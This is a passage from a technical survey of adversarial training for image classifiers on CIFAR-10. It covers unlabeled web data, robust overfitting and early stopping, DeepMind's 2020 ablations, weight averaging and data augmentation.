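| UAT++ | 70 | 200,000 | 86.75% | 62.89% | 55.04% |
| UAT++ | 106 | 200,000 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

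The paper's headline gain of almost four points is the difference between TRADES at 52.58% and the 106-layer network at 56.30%. Of that gain, 2.95 points came with the deeper networks. At equal depth, the 200,000 web images added only 0.77 points under MultiTargeted, though they had added 5.07 under the weaker attack. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a point on each accuracy measurement.

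The comparison has no 106-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from depth and how much from the extra data. On the enlarged training sets, the 34-layer network had low robust accuracy even on its training images, which suggests that it was too small to make use of them. A deeper network may have been necessary for the extra data to help.

The 34-layer comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the web images either. UAT++ and TRADES use different losses, and the UAT networks had a width multiplier of 8, while the TRADES network had 10. With equal widths, the web images might have looked somewhat better.

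With the 500,000-image set, the network did more than three points worse than TRADES, and its clean accuracy was over seven points lower than with the 200,000-image set. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to the larger share of images that did not belong to the CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues had analysed the effect of irrelevant examples in the Gaussian model. If only a fraction α of the unlabeled examples is relevant, the learner needs 1/α² times as many in total as it would if all were relevant, or four times as many when half are irrelevant. In that model, though, irrelevant examples only increase the number needed, and a larger set that contains the smaller one should not give a worse result.

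The record held up reasonably well under scrutiny. SPSA, which doesn't use gradients, left the 106-layer network with 64.9% accuracy, while ordinary PGD with 20 restarts left it with 61.1%, so there was no sign that masked gradients were hiding easy adversarial examples. However, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by nearly five points more than PGD did. On a few of the images where only MultiTargeted succeeded, separate PGD runs ended at quite different losses, which points to some masking.

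### Four papers and one on pre-training

Carmon and colleagues' method, robust self-training, is almost the same as UAT-FT. It differs mainly in training the robust network with the TRADES loss instead of plain adversarial training.

Carmon and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10, even though they added 500,000 images from 80M-TI, the quantity that had harmed UAT++. Their WRN-28-10 had 89.7% clean accuracy and kept 62.5% under a PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES network. When they trained their own network with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, and stopped when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest, it reached 54.1% under attack. Comparing 62.5% with 54.1% estimates the effect of the additional images better than the UAT table does, because both networks have the same architecture and loss.

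AutoAttack, which appeared the next year, gave the same ordering. On the RobustBench leaderboard, Carmon and colleagues' network, which is smaller but was trained on more images, has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, compared with 56.03% for the 106-layer UAT++ network.

Part of this may be due to how the two groups chose their images. Carmon and colleagues trained their selection network on the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for everything else, so it had learned to recognize irrelevant images. The UAT selection network was trained on only the ten classes and had to assign every image to one of them. Even so, many of the images labeled "frog" or "deer" in Carmon and colleagues' set showed neither animal. Their networks still became noticeably more robust when only half of the added images were relevant. The groups also used different losses and training schedules. DeepMind studied the quantity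 and quality of the added images again in 2020.

In other experiments by Carmon and colleagues, networks trained without the unlabeled images suffered from robust overfitting, and the network trained with them did not. Standard data augmentation did not replace the unlabeled images. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2%, still below what early stopping alone achieved, and the more elaborate AutoAugment made no difference. A network trained with pseudo-labels but without adversarial training had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

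On SVHN, where true labels existed for the 531,000 additional images, pseudo-labels worked almost as well as true labels. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the additional images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. This agrees with DeepMind's few-label tests, which used much less labeled data.

Carmon and colleagues also reported certified accuracy, which does not depend on the strength of any attack, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. They used randomized smoothing, in which a classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The margin of the vote determines how large a perturbation the prediction is guaranteed, with high probability, to withstand. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius, the unlabeled images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

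Zhai and colleagues divided robust error into an accuracy term and a stability term, much as DeepMind did. During training, they labeled each unlabeled image with the current network's predicted class. With 10,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, adding the other 40,000 without labels raised robust accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack from 37.48% to 42.48%. Training with all 50,000 labels gave 49.99%, so the unlabeled images gave about 40% of the gain that labeling them would have given. With 5,000 labels, the share was about 15%.

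Fixed pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier probably explain much of the difference from UAT++. A robust network in training is less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one, so its labels are worse. When Carmon and colleagues compared the two methods on their 500,000 images, a network that only had to keep its own predictions stable reached 56.5% robust accuracy, against 62.5% with fixed pseudo-labels. The strength of the attack during training mattered even more. When Zhai and colleagues used one PGD step instead of seven, robust accuracy was 2.27% with 10,000 labels and 0.12% with 5,000.

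The fourth group, Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), instead gave each unlabeled image a soft label in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*. A soft label is a set of class weights, which here depend on the adversarial loss for each class. They reported improvements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with some of the training labels removed. Neither they nor Zhai and colleagues added new images to CIFAR-10, so both groups' results concern training with fewer labels and did not raise the best known robust accuracy.

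Labeled images from another task were the main alternative at the time. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika trained a network adversarially on ImageNet and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. It reached 57.4% accuracy under 20-step attacks, but a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts reduced this to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set. A 34-layer network trained using UAT++ with 200,000 filtered, unlabeled web images did about as well.

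### Very few labels, and the loss of the dataset

The decline from 54.1% to 47.7% as UAT's labels fell from 4,000 to 1,000 pointed to a weakness of pseudo-labeling, which needs a reasonable classifier to start from. Gowal, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind studied this weakness in *Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-label, High-data Regime*, an ICLR 2021 paper. They found that the robust accuracy of pseudo-labeling drops sharply when labels are very scarce, contrary to what the theorem for the Gaussian model had suggested.

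Their alternative, Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents (BYORL), trains the main network without labels and uses them only afterwards, to fit a linear classifier on the network's internal representation. During training, the network receives one randomly altered version of an image and learns to predict the representation that a slowly updated copy of itself computes for another version. An attacker perturbs the input to make this prediction as poor as possible. With 500 labels, Gowal, Huang and colleagues reported robustness on CIFAR-10 close to the best then known. The Gaussian theorem had suggested that very few labels could be enough for robustness, and this result came closer to that than pseudo-labeling had.

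By then 80M-TI was no longer officially available. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed in *Large Image Datasets: A Pyrrhic Win for Computer Vision?* that its search words included racist and misogynistic slurs, and that pictures of people were filed under them. Its creators, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, withdrew it that June and asked researchers to delete their copies, explaining that the images were too many and too small to check by hand. The lack of human curation that led to the withdrawal was also why DeepMind had chosen the dataset in 2019, as a realistic test of cheap data. The selected subsets still circulated, and DeepMind's papers of 2020 and 2021 continued to report results with them.

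## Testing the limits of adversarial training, 2020

Researchers could also improve on Mądry and colleagues' 2017 result without extra images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy throughout training instead of only at the end. They found that the network was considerably more robust halfway through training than at the end.

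### Robust overfitting

A training schedule usually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, in a few sudden steps. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack. By the end of training, that figure had dropped to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images had kept falling. Such a drop is rare in ordinary training, and practitioners commonly train for as long as their computing resources allow.

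The same thing happened on other datasets and under other threat models. The table lists robust accuracy, converted from the error rates that Rice and colleagues reported.

| Dataset | Threat model | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
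| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The obvious remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the best point in training. TRADES had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack, well above plain adversarial training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% under the same attack. TRADES had itself relied on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran the published TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Earlier comparisons had therefore compared a network stopped at a good point with one trained for too long. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains from virtually all the recent improvements to the training algorithm.

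The researchers held back 1,000 training images for validation, because choosing the stopping point by test accuracy would be a form of cheating. For a ResNet-18, a smaller network, stopping at the best validation result gave 53.1% test accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% at the best point of the run.

No other remedy they tried, used alone, did better than early stopping. Without early stopping, the best setting of cutout ended with 51.2% robust accuracy. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, ended with 50.9%, and penalising large weights gave 44.8% at best. Adding 500,000 pseudo-labeled web images did better than early stopping alone, but only when combined with it. With the added images, robust accuracy fluctuated so much from epoch to epoch that the final networks averaged 52.9%, but the best checkpoint reached 59.8%.

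Rice and colleagues varied the width of a Wide ResNet and found that wider networks generally had better robust accuracy, both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training. Robust accuracy fell between those two points at every width, so having too many weights for the training set did not by itself explain robust overfitting.

### The design of DeepMind's study

Rice and colleagues had found that simply stopping training earlier could match the gains from two years of new methods, so other ordinary choices might matter as much. Partly for this reason, Gowal and colleagues systematically studied adversarial training, training more than 150 robust networks and usually changing one choice at a time.

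Their baseline was a WRN-28-10, which has 36 million weights. They trained it with Mądry and colleagues' loss and ten PGD steps per training image, in two data settings. The first used only the 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, in batches of 128 for 200 epochs. The second added the 500,000 pseudo-labeled web images that Carmon and colleagues had selected from 80M-TI, and ran for 19,500 steps with 512 labeled and 512 web images in each batch.

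For each variant, the researchers trained two networks and tracked robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images. They kept the best checkpoint from the better run and tested it with AA+MT. Ten repetitions of the baseline gave a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23% without web images and 58.41 ± 0.25% with them. A difference of a few tenths of a point from these figures could easily be noise, particularly since each variant's result came from the better of two runs.

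The table lists the variants that helped in at least one setting. Each variant differs from the first row only in the change listed, so its gains are relative to that row.

| Change to the baseline | CIFAR-10 only | With web images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES loss | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| MART loss | 51.93% | 58.25% |
| 16 PGD steps in training | 51.31% | 58.87% |
| Training radius of 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 58.77% |
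| Batch size of 512 | 51.68% | 57.75% |
| SiLU activation | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| Weight averaging, best decay rate | 52.31% | 59.14% |
| Different selection of 500,000 web images | – | 59.12% |
| 3:7 mix of labeled and web images | – | 59.36% |
| WRN-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% |

The largest difference in the table, between its two columns, comes from the web images. With the same network and loss, they added 7.6 points, about three times as much as the best change of architecture.

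### The training loss and the training attack

TRADES improved robust accuracy by about one point both with and without web images, which contradicted Rice and colleagues. But it lowered clean accuracy from 84.85% to 82.74% without web images and from 90.93% to 88.36% with them.

A few days before DeepMind's study, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) published *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, which found a likely reason for the disagreement. The two methods that Rice and colleagues compared differed in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, as well as in their loss. Weight decay was 0.0002 in the original TRADES code and 0.0005 in Rice and colleagues' experiments. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with each combination of loss and weight decay and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

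| Weight decay | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES is better in both rows. But plain adversarial training with the higher weight decay beats TRADES with the lower one, which is close to the comparison that Rice and colleagues made. Early stopping explains a large part of the gap between the 2017 network and its successors, but the claim that TRADES adds nothing beyond early stopping is wrong when both methods use the same settings.

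Gowal and colleagues also varied the search for perturbations. With the TRADES loss, they tried searching for the highest cross-entropy instead of the largest change in prediction. This raised robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76% without web images, but lowered it from 59.45% to 58.98% with them. When they used plain adversarial training with the TRADES search for the largest change in prediction, clean accuracy without web images rose to 88.21% and robust accuracy fell to 48.53%.

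More PGD steps during training improved robust accuracy, with diminishing returns. Without web images, robust accuracy was 33.48% with one step, 47.91% with four, 50.05% with eight and 51.31% with sixteen. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so sixteen steps took roughly one and a half times as much compute as ten and raised robust accuracy by another half point. Pang and colleagues tried to save steps by starting training with a weaker attack and strengthening it later. Under a 10-step PGD test, this seemed to lower a ResNet-18's robust accuracy by less than one point, while clean accuracy rose by three or four. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by about two points or more.

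Training with a slightly larger radius than the test radius raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by up to one percentage point without web images, and by less with them. For TRADES, a 10% larger radius raised robust accuracy to 52.80% without web images but did not help with them. Both a larger radius and TRADES trade some clean accuracy for robustness, so it makes sense that their benefits overlap.

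### Training length, weight decay and batch size

Even with early stopping, robust accuracy depended on the length of the training schedule. Without web images, it rose from 47.25% with 50 epochs to 50.80% with 200, then fell to 50.16% with 400. With half a million web images added, the best length was 400 epochs (counted in units of 50,000 images), and doubling it to 800 lowered robust accuracy from 58.41% to 56.98%. Much larger training sets come closer to removing the harm from training too long. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that with 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training.

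Sudden reductions in the learning rate worked better than gradual ones. A smooth cosine schedule gave 47.49% without web images and 57.87% with them. Rice and colleagues had also found that smoother schedules never reached as high a peak as the one with sudden drops. DeepMind's largest network, though, did slightly better with the cosine schedule when it trained with web images.

The two studies from autumn 2020 disagree on weight decay. Pang and colleagues reviewed the settings in 21 papers and found three values of weight decay, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and batch sizes from 32 to 256. In their own experiments, using a weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 reduced the accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 56.60% to 49.45% under 10-step PGD and from 52.19% to 46.43% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy hardly changed. These drops are larger than most of the improvements reported in the surveyed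 papers, so a new method could appear better because of a setting that its inventors had not thought about.

DeepMind's WRN-28-10 was much less sensitive to weight decay. Without web images, its robust accuracy was 50.72% with a weight decay of 0.0001 and 50.80% with 0.0005. With web images, the difference was one point. Only removing weight decay altogether caused a loss of about five points in each setting. Both groups kept the best checkpoint, so early stopping alone doesn't explain why their results differed. The networks, schedules and software also differed, and neither paper isolates which of these matters. A weight decay of 0.0005 was at or near the best in both studies and is a safe default, but the seven-point effect may not carry over to other setups.

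Batch size mattered less. The best size was 512 without web images and 1,024, the largest tested, with them. Pang and colleagues found that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, had a stronger effect. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%.

The studies also differ on label smoothing, which replaces a label that assigns all probability to one class with one that gives the other classes a small probability. Pang and colleagues gained between half a point and one point from moderate smoothing. Gowal and colleagues saw no clear pattern. Smoothing the pseudo-labels of the web images slightly lowered robust accuracy, though the team had expected it to help with wrong pseudo-labels.

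More elaborate data augmentation also failed to help in DeepMind's tests. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, reduced robust accuracy from 58.41% to 52.48% in training with web images. AutoAugment and AugMix reduced it less. Only converting a random fifth of the images to greyscale helped, raising robust accuracy by 0.69 points without web images and 0.29 with them. Augmentation proved useful a year later, when combined with weight averaging.

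### Weight averaging and activation functions

At every training step, weight averaging updates a second set of weights, θ′, from the current weights θ:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training proceeds as before, and only testing uses θ′. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) steps, where τ is the decay rate. With τ = 0.995, that is about 200 steps, and weights from 1,000 steps earlier count for less than 1% as much as the current ones. The method needs a second copy of the weights but almost no extra computation.

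Weight averaging was already common in ordinary training. In adversarial training without web images, it raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points at τ = 0.9975, more than TRADES did, and unlike TRADES it left clean accuracy unchanged. With web images, the gain was 0.7 points at τ = 0.995. Raising τ to 0.999 still worked well without web images, giving 52.21%, but with them it gave 57.16%, below the baseline. This is probably because the runs with web images had only a quarter as many steps, so an average over 1,000 steps covered about 5% of the run and included many older, less robust weights.

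Gowal and colleagues proposed that averaging the weights helps partly because it makes early stopping easier. Without averaging, robust accuracy peaked only briefly after the second reduction in the learning rate, so a checkpoint could miss the peak. The averaged weights stayed near their peak robust accuracy for about 25 epochs.

Averaging weights delays robust overfitting but doesn't prevent it. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) explains that older weights gradually lose their influence on the moving average, so the averaged model eventually overfits too. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) adds that the benefit can depend strongly on the decay rate and the epoch when averaging starts.

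The activation function is the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between its layers. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives it a sharp corner at zero. SiLU, also called Swish, is a smooth function of similar shape:

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

SiLU gained 0.6 points without web images and 1.1 with them. Earlier work on ImageNet had attributed such gains to smoothness, which should give the attacker and the trainer better gradients. DeepMind's other results don't fit that explanation well. Softplus, which is also smooth, was slightly worse than ReLU in both settings, and ELU was worse by more than 1.5 points. Pang and colleagues found that softplus helped a ResNet-18 but helped wide networks less. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla and colleagues (2021) instead pointed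 to low curvature, which functions with a corner, such as leaky ReLU, can also have. In their experiments, low-curvature activations reduced the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. Leaky ReLU gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points in DeepMind's study, too little to distinguish from noise.

### Depth and width

To measure how much larger networks help, Gowal and colleagues varied depth and width separately, with plain adversarial training throughout.

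| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With web images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| WRN-28-20 | 51.78% | 59.90% |
| WRN-34-20 | 52.91% | 60.90% |
| WRN-46-10 | 52.02% | 59.40% |
| WRN-46-15 | 52.74% | 60.56% |
| WRN-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% |

Increasing depth or width improved robustness, but depth helped more for the same training time. A WRN-46-15 and a WRN-28-20 each took about five hours to train, and the deeper network's robust accuracy was higher by 0.96 points without web images and by 0.66 with them. Clean accuracy also rose with size. Without web images, it was 84.85% for the smallest network in the table and 87.22% for the largest. Most of the other changes that improved robustness left clean accuracy about the same or lowered it.

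Network size and extra data seem to have helped almost independently. Going from the smallest to the largest network added 2.4 points without web images and 2.7 with them. Even a 28-layer network gained 7.6 points from Carmon and colleagues' images, so a lack of layers probably doesn't explain the small gain at the same depth in 2019. The selection of images is an obvious possible cause.

### Which web images, and how many

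In 2019, DeepMind obtained better results with 200,000 web images than with 500,000. Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different selection procedure, which followed Carmon and colleagues' method but used another classifier, with 95.86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each larger set contains the smaller ones and adds images the classifier was less confident about.

Each run had the same number of training steps and drew about ten million web images, counting repeats, so each image in a larger set was repeated fewer times. The middle column follows from the batch size and the number of steps.

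| Web images | Uses of each image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000, new selection | 50 | 57.29% |
| 500,000, new selection | 20 | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000, new selection | 10 | 58.89% |
| 500,000, Carmon and colleagues | 20 | 58.41% |

Increasing the set from 200,000 to 500,000 images added 1.83 points, well beyond the noise. More data now helped at sizes similar to those used in 2019, which supports the view that the earlier set had been too irrelevant rather than too large. The new selection was also 0.71 points better than Carmon and colleagues' set of the same size, so replacing one good classifier with another gained about as much as weight averaging did with web images.

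Gowal and colleagues called the increase from 500,000 to a million images detrimental, saying that the harm from irrelevant images outweighed the benefit of having more. The drop is only 0.23 points, though, no larger than the variation between identical baseline runs. The experiment shows that the second half-million images didn't help under this schedule, but not that they did harm. The network also saw each image only half as often, so any drop could come from less relevant images or from less training on each one.

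In a second experiment, Gowal and colleagues varied the proportions of labeled and web images in each batch, using Carmon and colleagues' set. The experiment gives some reason to think that the million-image set could still have been useful. Baseline batches were half labeled and half web images, so with 50,000 labeled and 500,000 web images, the network saw each labeled image ten times as often as each web image.

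| Labeled to web images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10:0 | 50.80% |
| 9:1 | 51.79% |
| 7:3 | 56.58% |
| 5:5 | 58.41% |
| 4:6 | 59.04% |
| 3:7 | 59.36% |
| 2:8 | 59.13% |
| 1:9 | 58.06% |

The best ratio of labeled to web images was 3:7, although 4:6 and 2:8 were nearly as good. At 3:7, each labeled image still appeared about four times as often as each web image. At 1:9, they appeared almost equally often, and robust accuracy was only 1.3 points below its peak. Selected web images with guessed labels were evidently fairly good substitutes for labeled CIFAR-10 images.

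The 3:7 mix was also the best for the set of a million images, where it gained 1.32 points over equal shares, compared with 0.95 for Carmon and colleagues' set. That puts the result for the larger set at about 60.2%. Gowal and colleagues took the bigger gain as a hint that larger collections could improve robustness further. They did not report the 3:7 mix for their own selection of 500,000 images, so it is unclear whether the second 500,000 helped. The gains from the 3:7 mix do show that the value of extra data depended on how often training used it, as well as on its quantity and relevance.

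### The combined networks

Gowal and colleagues then combined the changes that had worked. The final recipe used TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights. When training with web images, they also used the 3:7 mix and the cosine schedule. They applied the settings they had chosen for ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 to the ℓ2 threat model and to CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of images into 100 classes.

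| Benchmark | Web images | Clean | AutoAttack | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | No | 85.29% | 57.20% | 53.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.88% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | No | 90.90% | 74.50% | 69.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | Yes | 94.74% | 80.53% | 72.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | No | 60.86% | 30.03% | 18.95% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes | 69.15% | 36.88% | 28.42% |

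The paper's abstract misprints the last result as one for CIFAR-10. The earlier records on CIFAR-100, where the gains look the most impressive, belonged to ResNet-18 networks, which are far smaller than a WRN-70-16. The CIFAR-10 network at 57.20%, trained without web images, was more robust than the 106-layer UAT++ network that DeepMind had trained with 200,000 web images in 2019.

DeepMind improved on the previous CIFAR-10 record with web images by 6.4 points, which can be roughly divided using the tables. Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had 59.47% robust accuracy under AA+MT, and DeepMind's recipe raised this to 62.76% with a network of the same size. The WRN-70-16 reached 65.87%, so the larger network accounts for 3.1 points. Training the WRN-70-16 on Carmon and colleagues' images instead of the new selection gave 65.06%, so the choice of images accounts for about 0.8 points. The remaining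 2.5 points come mostly from weight averaging, SiLU and the 3:7 mix, since Carmon and colleagues had already used TRADES.

In training without web images, the training recipe mattered more than the final increase in network size. A WRN-34-20 reached 56.86%, 3.1 points above the previous best network of the same size. The WRN-70-16, with over 40% more weights, scored only 0.34 points higher.

The individual gains are close to additive. For the WRN-28-10 with web images, adding the separate gains from TRADES, averaging, SiLU, the 3:7 mix and the new selection to the baseline of 58.41% gives 62.97%, and the combined network reached 62.76%. For the WRN-34-20 without web images, the same calculation, including the gain from a batch size of 512, gives 57.0%, and the measured figure was 56.8%. Pang and colleagues found their own tricks less additive, particularly on wide networks. But DeepMind's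 results suggest that its changes addressed fairly separate weaknesses, and that the record came from a large gain from data plus ordinary gains of about one point each.

Between the first WRN-28-10 baseline with web images and the final network, robust accuracy rose by 7.5 points but clean accuracy by only 0.2. The larger network alone would have raised clean accuracy by about a point, but TRADES alone had lowered it by 2.6 points on the baseline network.

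The measurements show little sign of gradient masking. The final network's accuracy was 67.16% under a 40-step PGD attack, only 1.3 percentage points higher than under AA+MT. The gradient-free Square Attack found no adversarial examples for images on which the other attacks had failed.

Gowal and colleagues used "limits" to mean how far the existing form of adversarial training could go when every component was well chosen. They wanted to establish this so that later researchers could tell whether an improvement came from a new idea or from better tuning. They did not derive a ceiling on robust accuracy or claim that 65.88% was one, although they thought that "fundamentally new techniques might be needed" for further progress. In their ablations, robust accuracy was still rising slowly with network size, and they had tested only one source of extra images.

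### Flatter minima

Three other groups worked on the same problem at almost the same time. Pang and colleagues' best WRN-34-20, trained with TRADES and better settings, reached 54.39% robust accuracy without external data, compared with 56.86% for DeepMind's network of the same size. Pang's group did not test weight averaging or SiLU, which could account for most of the difference, according to DeepMind's ablations.

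Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, came closer, at 56.17%, with a method that attacks the weights as well as the images. They started from the idea that a network generalises better when its weights lie in a flat region, where small changes to them hardly affect the adversarial loss. If ρ(w) is the adversarial training loss for weights w, their method solves

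min over w of [ max over v of ρ(w + v) ]

where v is a perturbation of the weights. In each training step, the trainer first finds perturbed images, then looks for the change v that raises the loss on them most, and updates the weights to reduce the loss at that worst point. A sharp minimum does badly under this objective because a nearby set of weights has a much higher loss. Layers differ greatly in the size of their weights, so the limit on v is relative. In each layer, the perturbation may be at most a fixed fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights.

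Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, found the benefit of weight averaging independently of DeepMind. They combined it with self-distillation, in which a network learns from the softer class probabilities of previously trained networks rather than from labels alone. Across five datasets and several training methods, the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points. DeepMind's averaging experiments had shown almost no effect on clean accuracy, so that gain may come mainly from the distillation.

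Weight averaging also tends to find flat regions, and Gowal and colleagues suspected that it already provided much of the benefit of weight perturbation. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness directly, using metrics that don't change when the weights are rescaled. Flatness decreased as robust overfitting set in, so early stopping in effect selected a flatter solution. The more robust variants of adversarial training also ended in flatter regions. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) likewise describes most remedies for robust overfitting as finding flatter minima. Early stopping, weight averaging and weight perturbation are thus all associated with flatness, but this correlation doesn't establish that flatness causes robustness. Wu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence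 of causation, because they changed flatness deliberately and robust accuracy rose.

A different line of work looks at how the loss changes with the image instead of the weights. DeepMind had tried this in 2019, when Qin, Martens and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error γ that a linear approximation of the loss ℓ makes anywhere in the perturbation ball. They proved that

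|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ

and trained networks with a penalty derived from this bound, since a loss that is nearly linear and has a small gradient leaves an attacker little to gain. Li and Spratling (2022) later returned to the loss as a function of the image to explain robust overfitting. They traced it to the minimisation of the loss on clean images and found that penalising the loss gradients reduced it.

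## Data augmentation with weight averaging, 2021

Almost all CIFAR-10 training uses some data augmentation. Each time an image is used, the training code may mirror it and shift it by up to four pixels, so the network rarely trains on the same pixels twice. Stronger augmentation makes ordinary classifiers more accurate, but by the end of 2020 three groups had tried it in adversarial training and found it did not help.

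In DeepMind's 2020 study, a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 50.80% robust accuracy with flips and shifts. AutoAugment, which uses distortions that an algorithm selected for ordinary accuracy, gave 50.37%. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, gave 50.12%, and RandAugment gave 47.37%. None of the three methods helped, though the first two losses were small. DeepMind had used each method's default settings, which suited ordinary training. Rice and colleagues had tuned their augmentations, with little more success. Their ResNet-18's best checkpoint reached 53.3% with Cutout, the same as without it, and 53.7% with MixUp.

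In March 2021, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues argued in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that augmentation does help when the trainer also averages the network's weights. They later split this preprint into two papers for the NeurIPS 2021 machine-learning conference. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* covers the augmentation experiments and adds more networks, another dataset and new evidence on why averaging helps. The other paper covers training on generated images. The preprint's headline result of 64.20% robust accuracy used both augmentation and generated images. Augmentation without generated images gave 60.07% in both the preprint and the augmentation paper.

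### Cutout, MixUp and CutMix

To compare the three main augmentations, suppose the training image shows a cat and the trainer has also sampled an image of a truck. Each image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels.

Cutout hides part of a training image but keeps its label. DeepMind's default version places a 16-by-16 square at a random position and fills it with the average colour of the dataset. A square that lies wholly inside the image hides 256 pixels, or a quarter of the image, and one that overlaps the edge hides less.

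MixUp blends the whole of both images, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x′ = λ · x_cat + (1 − λ) · x_truck

y′ = λ · y_cat + (1 − λ) · y_truck

With λ = 0.8, a pixel with a red value of 200 in the cat image and 100 in the truck image gets the value 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180. The new label is 80% cat and 20% truck. The trainer draws λ at random from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. With α = 0.2, DeepMind's default, about two thirds of the blends take at least 90% from one of the images. With α = 1.4, the best value in Rice and colleagues' tests, only about 12% do, and most blends visibly show both images.

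CutMix replaces a square of the cat image with the square at the same position in the truck image. A 16-by-16 square leaves 768 cat pixels and 256 truck pixels, so the label is 75% cat and 25% truck. DeepMind chose the area of the patch at random, with every share of the image equally likely.

For this last image, the cross-entropy loss is

−0.75 · log p(cat) − 0.25 · log p(truck)

which is smallest when the network gives the cat a probability of 75% and the truck 25%.

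Rebuffi and colleagues augmented each image and then searched for a harmful perturbation of the augmented image. The reverse order did significantly worse because the pasted or blank square erased part of the perturbation, which weakened the training attack.

### Why averaging might need augmentation

The idea came from networks trained with web images. Averaging their weights raised robust accuracy even though they had no robust overfitting to delay. With CIFAR-10 alone, overfitting eventually made the averaged network worse too. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore hypothesised that averaging helps more when robust accuracy stays level late in training. If so, an augmentation that kept robust accuracy from declining could be useful even if it never produced a better single checkpoint.

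They first tested the hypothesis with MixUp. Without averaging, the MixUp network's best robust accuracy was clearly lower than that of a network trained with crops (random four-pixel shifts), but its accuracy did not fall after peaking. With averaging, the MixUp network's robust accuracy kept rising until the end of training and overtook that of the cropped network, whose averaged weights slowly became less robust. CutMix also kept robust accuracy steady, at a higher level than MixUp did. Cutout did not prevent robust overfitting, so under the hypothesis it should gain less from averaging.

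### Results on CIFAR-10

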